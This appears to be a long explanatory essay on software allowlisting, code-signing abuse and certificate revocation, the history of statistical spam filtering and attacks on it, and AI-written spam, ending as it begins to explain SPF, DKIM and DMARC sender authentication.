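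An allowlist is easy to maintain on a cash machine, which runs the same few programs for years. Nobody needs to install anything on it, and the bank decides when to update it. Shop tills and many servers also have fixed jobs, and Silicon UK reported that McAfee bought a company that specialised in allowlisting for tills. The head of CoreTrace, a company that sold allowlisting software, told eWeek that the technique also suited industrial control systems, because it used less memory than antivirus software and did not need to download signatures. CoreTrace had a commercial interest in saying so, but as much as 60% of its revenue came from industrial and similar customers, which suggests that some of them agreed.

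In its 2015 *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, the US standards agency NIST recommends allowlisting most strongly for high-risk computers where security matters more than the freedom to run any program. It advises organisations to weigh the benefits against the disruption to their work.

Allowlisting can considerably disrupt work on a general-purpose PC. An accountant may need a tax program the day before a deadline, or a researcher may want to try a tool a colleague wrote last week. If approval takes three days, people will press for exceptions or find another computer. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Silicon UK that there would always be a "graylist" of software on neither the good list nor the bad one, and that companies needed both lists. The reply to Nachenberg therefore works well for computers whose owner decides what they are for, but poorly when users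 keep finding new uses for them.

### App stores as allowlists

Apple found another answer to the upkeep problem. An iPhone runs only software with a digital signature that Apple has authorised, which for most users means apps from Apple's own store. If the maker of a PDF reader releases version 5.2, it must send it to Apple for review before customers can install it, so users have no list to maintain. Apple's store has about two million apps, so a company evidently can keep a very large allowlist if it controls the device and can require software makers to get its approval.

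When Apple limited iPhones to apps from its own store in 2008, a year after the first iPhone went on sale, customers had no older programs that the rule would break. Windows users had decades' worth of older programs. Microsoft has sold some PCs in "S mode", which allows only apps from the Microsoft Store, but it lets owners leave S mode permanently for free.

Deciding which programs belong on an allowlist often involves content scanning. In SC Magazine's *Whitelisting white horse or white lie*, a former Microsoft employee recalls spending more than seven years scanning files with a large amount of antivirus software to make sure the company did not release or digitally sign infected ones. The writer had since joined an antivirus company and was arguing against the claims made for allowlisting, but is right about the work behind a list. A publisher or app store can scan each release once,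 thoroughly and before anyone runs it, instead of leaving every customer's computer to scan it in a fraction of a second. But if the scan misses something, the harmful program reaches customers with the publisher's approval.

Origin checks can also work without reviewing the software. Android phones have long let owners install apps from outside Google's store. In 2025 Google announced that developers of such apps would have to verify their identity before most Android phones would install the apps normally, starting with four countries in September 2026. Google compared the requirement to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. It later promised to let experienced users install apps from unverified developers after a series of warnings.

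## Approved software that did harm

Under a publisher rule, a computer runs whatever an approved company has signed. The digital signature shows who vouched for a program, but a harmful program can have a valid signature. An attacker can steal a company's signing key, obtain a certificate under a false name, or tamper with an update before its publisher signs it. An attacker can also misuse a genuine program that is already approved.

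### The theft of Bit9's signing key

Bit9, an American security company, sold allowlisting software that treated any file with Bit9's own digital signature as safe. In July 2012 attackers broke into one of its web servers through a common type of flaw and installed software to keep their access. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013), a Bit9 employee had started a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that held an old signing certificate. Bit9 had not used the certificate since January, but it was valid until May 2013. The attackers used it to sign malware, which they sent to three of Bit9's customers.

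Bit9's software worked as designed on those customers' computers. The malware had a genuine Bit9 signature, so the software let it run. In a statement that KrebsOnSecurity (2013) published, the company admitted failing to install its own product on "a handful of computers" in its network. It learned of the theft only on 29 January 2013, when an outsider alerted it.

Bit9, which sold an alternative to lists of known malware, then gave several antivirus companies the hashes of 33 files that the attackers had signed. It also watched its own reputation service for them, according to Security Affairs' *Bit9 hacked, stolen digital certificates to sign malware*.

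Stolen keys were not new. Stuxnet had installed drivers signed with keys from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies.

### Certificates issued to criminals

Some criminals apply for certificates under somebody else's identity instead of breaking in to get them. Microsoft (2026) describes a group it calls Fox Tempest that was doing this as a business by May 2025. The group abused Microsoft's own Artifact Signing service, which checks software developers' identities and issues them certificates that last only 72 hours. Fox Tempest very likely passed the checks with stolen American and Canadian identities. It set up hundreds of accounts and obtained more than a thousand certificates.

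Fox Tempest's customers uploaded malware and got it back with a valid digital signature. They paid $5,000, $7,500 or $9,000, and those who paid more moved up the queue. One customer, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, used the service to get fake Microsoft Teams installers signed. The group bought advertisements that led people searching for Teams to a fraudulent download page. The installer gave the group remote access to the victim's computer, and in some cases the group then deployed ransomware.

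A 72-hour certificate limits how long a criminal can use it to sign files, but the signatures can last much longer. When a publisher signs a program, it can have a trusted service timestamp the signature, and Windows then accepts the signature even after the certificate expires. Somebody has to revoke the certificate to invalidate the signature on timestamped malware.

In May 2026 Microsoft seized the group's website, took hundreds of its virtual machines offline and said it had revoked over a thousand certificates. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group then tried to move its customers to another signing service.

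Businesses that make no software are convenient targets for this kind of identity theft because they do not expect anyone to sign programs in their name. *Five layers deep* (Rogue Authority, November 2026), an analysis produced by the AI model Claude, described malware signed with a new Extended Validation certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. Extended Validation certificates require stricter identity checks than ordinary ones.

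A rule that accepts any valid signature would allow that file, but a rule that approves publishers by name would block it, since hardly any company would have listed a chiropractor as a software supplier. On home computers, Smart App Control accepts any valid signature when Microsoft's cloud service cannot determine whether a program is safe, so these computers are more exposed to this trick than those of a company with a short list of approved publishers.

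### The SolarWinds update

A list of approved publishers does not help if one of them unknowingly releases malware. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many large organisations used to monitor their networks. Attackers entered SolarWinds' network in 2019 and reached the computers that built Orion from its source code. In early 2020 they installed a program there that waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards, so the developers saw nothing unusual in their code. SolarWinds signed the compromised software as it signed every release, and from March 2020 customers could download it as an ordinary update.

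Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised update to SolarWinds' Orion software. The backdoor in it stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. The US government later said they had pursued nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

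Origin checks correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since. A hash rule would have blocked it until an administrator approved it, but the administrator would have had little reason to refuse. Antivirus scanning also missed the backdoor for months, and SolarWinds had advised customers to exclude Orion's folders from scanning so that the program would run smoothly. Customers who had not installed the update were safe, although the usual advice is to install updates promptly.

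### TanStack's hijacked release process

In May 2026 an attacker targeted TanStack in a similar way. TanStack is a popular collection of free components for building websites, which developers download from npm, a public registry. It prepared its releases on GitHub, where programmers store code and anyone can propose a change to a public project. Each TanStack package on npm came with a provenance record, a signed statement of which project and which automated process had produced it.

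The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker proposed a change containing malicious code.
2. A badly configured automatic check ran that code with the project's own privileges.
3. The code altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process also used.
4. When the release process next ran, it loaded the altered files, which copied its temporary publishing credential from memory.
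5. The attacker used the credential to publish malicious packages under TanStack's name.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared within six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. TanStack's release process had become a confused deputy, meaning that it used its own authority to publish on an outsider's behalf.

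All 84 versions had valid provenance records naming the right project and release process. SLSA (2026), the project that sets a standard for such records, explained that they were accurate because the release process had produced the packages while the attacker's code was running inside it. SLSA rejected reports that the packages met Level 3 of its standard, which requires a system that isolates each release so that other code cannot alter its cache or reach its signing credential. npm's records meet only Level 2. According to SLSA, a Level 3 system would have stopped this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but it concedes that Level 3 does not ensure that the source code is free of malicious code.

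An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. SLSA noted that the runs that published the malware had failed because a routine test caught a problem, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack sooner.

More attacks on npm followed. In June an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published malicious versions of at least 32 packages, again with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a worm in more than 400 packages.

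### Genuine programs put to hostile use

An attacker may not need to tamper with approved software to misuse it. In November 2026, Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python*, another of Claude's analyses, examined a Windows program named like a phone photo. The program quietly installed a genuine, signed copy of the Python interpreter, which runs scripts written in the Python programming language. It renamed the interpreter to look like part of Microsoft's OneDrive and added a small script that ran whenever Python started. The script connected to the attacker's server and ran whatever code the server sent.

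A scan of the interpreter would find nothing wrong, because it is the same program that ordinary programmers use, with a genuine signature. The harmful instructions arrived separately. A strict allowlist would probably have stopped this attack at the fake photo, which was signed with a three-day Microsoft certificate in the name of an audio-visual company. But if Python had already been installed and approved on the computer, the attacker would have needed only the script. The allowlist may have no file to check if the instructions go straight from a server into the interpreter's memory.

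Drivers are more dangerous to approve because they run in the core of Windows. In 2020 the security company Sophos described ransomware that brought along a genuine driver from the hardware maker Gigabyte, so victims did not need to own any Gigabyte hardware. The ransomware exploited a known flaw in the driver to get past Windows' own checks and shut down antivirus software. Gigabyte had already withdrawn the driver, but its signature was still valid.

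### How often malware carries a signature

In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras measured how attackers abused digital signatures on Windows. They started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had detected on customers' computers. About one in 67 was signed. They removed adware and similar nuisances and looked up the rest on VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of scanners on each file. They kept the 325 files that at least 20 scanners flagged as malicious. Of these, 136 had malformed signatures, usually because somebody had copied the signature from another program. The other 189 had proper signatures, made with 111 certificates.

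To work out how attackers had got the certificates, the researchers looked at what else each one had signed. If a certificate had signed both legitimate software and malware, an attacker had probably stolen its key from an honest publisher, and if it had signed only malware, the attacker had probably applied for it. By this test, 72 of the certificates were stolen. Certificate authorities had issued another 27 to attackers, 22 in the names of real companies and 5 in those of shell companies.

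Three more certificates belonged to developers whose computers had a virus called Induc. It inserted itself into programs as the developers compiled them, so they unknowingly signed infected programs. The researchers found Induc on 93,016 computers, only 180 of which belonged to developers.

They also tested whether an invalid signature could help malware get past a scanner. They took five unsigned ransomware files that almost every scanner on VirusTotal recognised. They then took two digital signatures from other programs and attached each one to a separate copy of every file, making ten new files. The signatures did not match the files, so a proper check would have rejected them. Yet 34 antivirus products that recognised the originals missed at least one of the new files, and three products missed eight. The researchers thought the scanners were saving time by checking signed files less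 thoroughly.

Vesselin Bontchev, a veteran antivirus researcher, disputed this in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Signed Malware* (2018). Adding a signature changes a file's hash, so a scanner that recognised the ransomware by its hash would miss the signed version even if it ignored signatures. Bontchev said adding random bytes would probably have had the same effect. Another reader replied that a scanner so easy to fool is a problem whatever the reason.

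Kim and colleagues did not report a test with random bytes, so their experiment does not show which explanation is right for most of the products. But one antivirus company confirmed that its product failed to check signatures properly, so in at least that product, an origin check had made content scanning worse.

### Revoking a certificate

When a certificate authority learns that someone has abused a certificate, it can revoke the certificate by adding it to a list that the authority signs and publishes. Windows can download the list or check a particular certificate with the authority.

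The authority must also choose a date from which the revocation applies. Suppose a publisher obtains a certificate in January, a thief signs malware with it in July, and the publisher discovers the theft in September. If the authority revokes the certificate from September, the malware's signature remains valid if it has a trusted timestamp. If it revokes the certificate from January, Windows rejects the malware but also everything the publisher signed with it. A date in July would be best, but the authority may not know when the thief first used the key. After Stuxnet, the authority revoked one of the stolen certificates from the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated legitimate programs the owner signed later.

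In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied revocation on a much larger scale, using 3.2 million signed malicious files.

| | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from trusted authorities that signed malware | 111 | 11,797 |
| Share of those certificates revoked | 24% | 18% |
| Share of revocations dated too late to cover all the malware | 26% | 24% |

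Both studies found that most of the abused certificates had not been revoked. The newer study found a lower revocation rate, but that does not necessarily mean authorities have become slower to act, because the two teams collected files differently and the newer team counted a file as malicious if as few as three scanners flagged it.

Some certificates have become impossible to revoke. An authority signs its revocation list with a key that has its own certificate. When that certificate expires, some authorities follow rules that require them to destroy the key, so they can no longer sign a new list. Malware signed with a certificate that can't be revoked still passes Windows' check if it has a timestamp. Zhao and colleagues call such certificates "ghost certificates" and found 3,789 that met the conditions, about 39% of the unrevoked certificates they examined. One major authority confirmed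 that, for this reason, it could not revoke a certificate they had reported.

Even a correct revocation protects only the computers it reaches. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found that failures in distributing revocations left some computers trusting revoked certificates.

### Lists of bad items inside allowlists

A system that runs only signed programs relies on a revocation list to identify certificates known to be bad. It therefore depends on "enumerating badness", the habit that Ranum wanted to replace with default deny.

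Microsoft maintains two more such lists for Windows. One is the blocklist that Australia's Level 2 requires, which covers legitimate programs, including several of Microsoft's own debugging and programming tools. Microsoft advises administrators to block the listed programs unless employees need them. The other list covers drivers that have known flaws or that attackers have used. Windows 11 has enforced it by default since 2022.

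Like virus signatures, the driver list needs regular updates. In 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that many Windows 10 computers had not received new entries for about three years. Microsoft also leaves some flawed drivers off the list because blocking them could stop hardware from working. For stronger protection, it recommends an allowlist of drivers.

Certificate authorities can also end up on a list of bad items. In autumn 2026 the Indian authority eMudhra discovered that a script had exposed some of its private keys while moving them between secure devices. It later revoked the certificates of eight more of its authorities, which it had first declared unaffected (The Hacker News, *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise*, 2026). In late October, Apple blocked the compromised certificates for programs that use its built-in certificate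 checks (hoakley, *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*, 2026). Some command-line tools on older Macs kept accepting the certificates until 20 November, when Apple removed the certificates with XProtect Remediator, its tool for cleaning up malware.

These lists are still much easier to keep than a list of all malware, because one entry can block many files. Zhao and colleagues traced 228,206 malware files to trusted authorities, and these were signed with only 11,797 certificates, or about 19 files per certificate. One certificate had signed 2,089. An allowlist also blocks most unknown programs, so the list of bad ones only has to cover items that the allowlist would let through. Ranum's arithmetic therefore partly holds, but the maintainers of an allowlist still need regular updates and learn of some threats only after they have done harm.

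### Apple's notarization

Apple tries to find harmful software before vouching for it. Since macOS Catalina in 2019, Macs have required by default that programs from outside Apple's store be notarized. The developer signs a program with a certificate from Apple and uploads it to Apple's automated system. The system scans it for malware and signing errors, usually within minutes, and issues a digital ticket if it finds nothing wrong. When someone first opens the program, the Mac checks for the ticket. Notarization is much less thorough than the review for Apple's store, which also considers what an app does and how it is designed.

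Notarization also gives Apple a record of which developer submitted the program, and Apple can later revoke the ticket. But malware can get past the scan. In August 2020 a student, Peter Dantini, found a website distributing notarized copies of Shlayer, a common family of Mac malware. The security researcher Patrick Wardle reported it to Apple, which revoked the developer's certificate the same day. Within two days the site was distributing new copies that Apple had also notarized.

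Notarization would probably not have stopped an attack like the one on SolarWinds either. SolarWinds would have submitted the infected update itself, and Apple's scanner would have had to detect a backdoor that other scanners missed for months.

### Whether these attacks are rarer and costlier

Supporters of origin checks can reply that such failures should be rare because abusing a signature is harder than evading a scanner. Such failures do appear to be rare. The 228,206 malware files with certificates from trusted authorities came from collections spanning many years, while Kaspersky alone detected more than twice that many malicious files per day in 2025. No study finds every signed malware file, but the gap is very large. Most signed malware in the 2026 study carried an invalid signature, which suggests that many attackers could not get a valid one or did not think it worth the trouble.

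It is harder to judge how much of a burden signature checks place on attackers. Attackers can generate new variants of malware automatically for almost nothing, while Fox Tempest charged at least $5,000 to sign malware. Bit9's chief technology officer, Harry Sverdlove, presented the breach as evidence of this burden, telling KrebsOnSecurity that the attackers "came after us because they weren't able to come after our customers directly". A reader objected that Bit9 had shown no evidence of failed attacks on those customers. The objection is fair, but the attackers did break into a second company, which suggests that the signature was worth having.

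A price of $5,000 would deter an amateur but not a successful ransomware group, and some ways of getting harmful software approved cost less. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who used fake identities to obtain 16 more certificates from the authority Sectigo after it had revoked the first two. In *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, a Russian news report on 75 stolen DigiCert signatures, Antipov (2026) says that hackers got into that authority's system through a screenshot in a support request. The TanStack attacker started by submitting a proposed change, which anyone can do for free.

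These attacks have also become more common. Zhao and colleagues report that the number of malware files signed with stolen or fraudulently obtained certificates increased fourfold between 2010–2016 and 2017–2023. Trent (2026) writes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that worms spreading through package registries "moved from novel to ordinary" during 2026.

A defender comparing content scanning with origin checks has to consider how much damage each failure does as well as how often each method fails. An attacker who gets one file past a scanner still has to persuade people to run it, but SolarWinds delivered the attackers' backdoor to as many as 18,000 customers, who installed it because they trusted the company.

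The reply is weakest for interpreters and flawed drivers. Python is free to download and already has a valid signature, so an attacker gets a trusted program for free. Blocking Python would stop the attack, but many companies need it. They can keep it on the approved list and restrict who may run it, which files it may open and which servers it may contact.

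## Spam filters that read the message

Allowlists work less well for email than for programs. Most people want to hear from some strangers, such as customers and job applicants, and even old friends write from new addresses. Spam defenses have therefore relied heavily on content scanning, which is usually called filtering when applied to mail.

### From hand-written rules to learned filters

Early filters followed rules that people wrote by hand, such as one that blocked any message containing "free money". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues argued that few users could write good rules, and that those who could would have to keep revising them as spam changed. Most rules also gave a plain yes or no. Because blocking a legitimate message is usually worse than letting spam through, they wanted a filter that estimated a probability and blocked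 only messages that were almost certainly junk by that estimate.

Researchers gave a learning program messages that people had already sorted into junk and legitimate mail. The program measured how often each word occurred in each group, used those frequencies to estimate how likely a new message was to be junk, and blocked any message that scored above 99.9%. In a test on 251 messages, a filter that used only words caught 94.3% of the junk but also blocked some legitimate mail. The researchers then added about 35 phrases and 20 other clues. Some of the most useful clues concerned a message's origin and delivery, such as whether the sender had a university address and whether the message arrived at night. With these additions, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail.

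A more realistic test used every message one person received in a week. The filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded as a curiosity, and the other two were unimportant news stories. The researchers concluded that the filter was ready for practical use. But a user who lost three messages a week would still have to check the junk folder in case an important message was there.

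### Graham's formula

The programmer Paul Graham brought learned filters to a much wider audience. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he describes first spending about six months on hand-written rules. Blocking every message with the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

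Graham then collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and wrote a program that gave each word a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a word appears 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail, or 0.1 times per spam message and 0.0025 times per legitimate one. Graham doubled the legitimate figure, to 0.005, to reduce false positives. The word's score is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.005), or about 0.95. He limited scores to between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave words new to the filter a score of 0.4. The program found clues that Graham had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which indicated spam as reliably as any pornographic term.

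To judge a new message, the filter took the 15 words with scores furthest from the neutral value of 0.5. If the scores are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the probability that the message is spam is

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)).

This is a simplified form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence. It assumes that a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate before the filter reads it, and that each word is a separate piece of evidence.

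For example, a message might contain three telling words, which score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.2. Multiplying the scores gives 0.1881. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.01, 0.05 and 0.8, and multiplying those gives 0.0004. The probability of spam is 0.1881 / (0.1881 + 0.0004), or about 0.998. Graham's filter blocked anything above 0.9, so it would block this message.

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked none of about 4,000 legitimate emails. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) describes a month in which an improved version missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. By then it had wrongly blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, leaving aside a few doubtful cases. Graham did not trust a rate based on so few errors. One of the five was a genuine message from Egypt, written entirely in capital letters like many Nigerian scams.

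These results come from one mailbox, Graham's own, and he had tuned the filter by trial and error. His legitimate mail was also unusually easy to recognise, because it often mentioned the programming language Lisp and his spam never did. Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin published a similar filter in 1998 that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham thought it did worse mainly because they ignored message headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. They had also trained it on only 160 spam messages.

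### Padding spam with innocent words

A spammer can exploit Graham's formula by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. Suppose the spammer keeps the sales pitch in the message above but adds five words that score 0.05 each. The first product falls from 0.1881 to about 0.00000006, while the second falls only from 0.0004 to about 0.0003. The probability of spam therefore drops from 0.998 to about 0.0002.

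Real filters limited this effect. Graham's used only the 15 words that scored furthest from neutral, and a typical spam message had more than 15 that scored 0.99, so the filter would ignore a word that scored 0.05. The spammer would need words that scored about 0.01, and these differ from person to person. "Lisp" would have helped a message reach Graham but not most other people. Some spam still got through by luck, including offers of programming services from Bulgaria that used the same vocabulary as Graham's real mail.

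SpamBayes, a free filter, began with Graham's formula. According to its *Background Reading*, the formula gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. The developers replaced it with a method that measures the evidence for spam and for legitimate mail separately. Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* gives the example of a friend who forwards a spam message during a conversation about spam. The evidence is strong in both directions, so the score is near 0.5, and SpamBayes marks the message "unsure" for the user to check. With Robinson's method, the three-word message above scores about 0.87, and the padding lowers this to about 0.28 instead of 0.0002.

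Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many words a spammer would need to add to messages to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, which scores each word separately, as Graham's did. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts the weights of all the words together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

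Adding random dictionary words to spam made it easier to catch, because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words could get spam past the filter, but it usually took more than 1,000 of them. Words that were common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them without access to the filter.

A spammer who could send test messages did better still. Lowd and Meek's program started with a legitimate message and turned it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocked it. It then added dictionary words to this borderline message, one by one, to see which got it through. A longer version of the search also ranked the words by strength.

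| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Short search (about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages) | 59 | 20 |
| Long search (about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages) | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter in normal use, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could test it.

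Retraining the filters on padded spam restored them almost completely. But the padding in the retraining messages came from the same word lists as the padding in the test, and a real spammer could look for new words. Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They also set the filters to block 10% of the mail labelled legitimate, far more than most users would accept, although some of the labels were wrong. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to attack.

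A spammer usually cannot see whether a message reached the inbox. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a way to find out, using a picture that loads from the spammer's server when the recipient opens the message. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, Graham-Cumming had a short list of words that would get spam through. Without this feedback, only 0.04% of the messages padded with random words got through. A mail program can block the feedback by not loading such pictures.

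Attackers can also cause false positives in filters that learn from mail. They fill spam with ordinary words, so that a filter trained on it begins to treat those words as signs of spam. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable, although one of the two defences they tried greatly reduced the damage.

### Filtering as a game

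A filter could be designed to anticipate a spammer's next trick rather than retrained after it appears. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer gains something from each delivered message, but each change counts against that gain because heavy editing weakens the sales pitch. The spammer therefore looks for the least damaging set of changes that will get past the filter, and makes them only if delivery is worth the damage.

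When a message looks legitimate, the filter in this model calculates which spam messages a spammer would have disguised in exactly this form, and how common those messages are. It blocks the message if the likelihood of disguised spam outweighs the risk of losing real mail.

The researchers tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93 under the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

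The spammer in this test behaved exactly as the filter was built to predict, and each side knew the other's costs. Real spammers are less predictable. Even in the simulation, the contest never settled over many rounds. Words that the spammer added became common in spam and stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them. They then became rare in spam and useful again, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

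The model also relied on spam continuing to be text. Around 2006 many spammers began putting their sales pitch in a picture, which left word filters almost nothing to read. Filter makers added software to recognise text in images, and spammers responded with speckled backgrounds and distorted letters. Graham had expected spammers to move the pitch to a web page, leaving only a bland sentence and a link in the email. One of the four messages his filter missed in 2003 was of this type. It invited the reader to look at somebody's new homepage, and the link led to an advertisement for a pornographic site.

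### Why filtering worked for most users

Spammers kept finding ways past filters, but people who use a large email provider now see little of the spam sent to them. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, so a 0.1% miss rate would let through about 14 million. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in December 2024, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would see about one missed message every six months. This rough estimate relies on the company's own figures, and Google cannot easily count missed spam that nobody reports.

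Large providers succeeded with shared spam filters, although Graham had preferred a separate filter for each user because spammers could test their messages against a shared one until something got through. A large provider sees the same campaign arrive in many mailboxes, so it can use reports from the first recipients to protect the rest. If a spammer sends a million copies of a new message and the provider blocks it after 1,000 have reached inboxes, it has stopped 99.9% of the campaign, even though its filter did not recognise the message at first.

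The provider also gets its training data from its users. Each click on "report spam" labels a message, and new reports update the labels as spam changes. In 2024 Google was using a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that the model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user-reported messages each day.

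An advertisement that gets past the filter also does the recipient little harm, while the spammer needs enormous numbers of deliveries to make a sale. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million messages. At that rate, a spammer whose messages all arrived would get one response for about every 67,000 sent. If a filter blocked 99.9% of them, the spammer would have to send about 67 million. A filter can therefore make ordinary spam unprofitable even if it lets some through.

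Google's 99.9% figure measures how much harmful or unwanted mail Gmail stops, not how much legitimate mail it blocks. Weak evidence suggests that businesses are finding it harder to reach Gmail inboxes. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of mail reaching those inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. The figures come from Validity, which sells services to companies that send marketing email. Some of the mail that missed the inbox was probably unwanted, so not all of it can be counted as false positives.

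### Spam written by language models

A language model can reword a message for every recipient, much as a polymorphic virus rewrites its decryption routine for every infection. This could reduce the advantage a provider gets from seeing the same campaign many times.

Spammers have quickly adopted AI to write their messages. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how the email security company and two American universities studied unwanted and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025, using software they had trained to recognise AI-written text. They measured the software's error rate on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer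 money.

The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, and some were reworded versions of one another. They were no more urgent in tone than emails written by people, so attackers seemed to be improving their wording but not changing their tactics. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that Wei Hao, the study's lead author, thought this made spam harder to detect. But Barracuda had caught all the emails in the study, including the AI-written ones, and the study could not count any that Barracuda missed.

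Scam text messages already vary widely in wording. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) reports that more than 95% of the scams in its collection resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. The researchers could not tell how many of them a language model had written. A filter that looks for repeated phrases would have trouble with such messages, but one that compares meanings might still group them. Rewording also doesn't remove other clues, such as shared links and the sender's reputation.

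Language models can help defenders judge meaning too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro as mail filters. Both detected phishing well without training examples but had difficulty separating spam from legitimate mail. That distinction is partly a matter of taste, because one person may consider a newsletter spam while another reads it every week. Providers therefore still need labels from their users.

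Personalised fraud is harder to filter. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. A system searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write a tailored phishing message. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing messages. It made no difference whether a person or a language model had written the generic ones, so the personal details mattered more than the quality of the writing.

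Such messages are harder to filter than ordinary spam because a provider may see each one only once, and a recipient who believes it will not report it. A single success can also cost a company a great deal of money. A fraudulent request to pay an invoice may match a genuine one word for word, so a filter that reads only the text cannot determine whether the finance director sent it.

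## How SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate a sender

A mail provider needs an origin check to tell whether the finance director really sent a message, but internet mail originally had none. In the early 1980s design, the sending computer supplied the sender's address and the receiving computer did not check it. Anyone with a mail server could use any address, just as anyone can write any return address on a letter.

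Three standards now help receivers authenticate a sender. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks which server a message came from. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a digital signature on the message. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) checks whether either result applies to the address that the recipient sees. All three authenticate a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, rather than a person. If a message from director@bank.example passes, the bank's systems authorized it, but the receiver still relies on the bank to stop a clerk from using the director's address.

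### Two sender addresses

Every email has two sender addresses. When one mail server connects to another, it first gives an envelope sender, the address to notify if delivery fails. It then sends the message, which has its own From line. Mail programs display the From line, and most people never see the envelope sender.

The envelope address and the From address often differ for good reasons. A bank may hire a marketing company to send its newsletter, and the company puts its own address on the envelope to learn which customers' addresses no longer work. A mailing list, which sends each member's message on to all the others, does the same. A receiver therefore can't simply refuse mail whose two addresses differ.

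### SPF

With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list goes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory in which computers look up domain names. Normally only the owner of bank.example can change the entries for bank.example. A simple SPF record looks like this:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`

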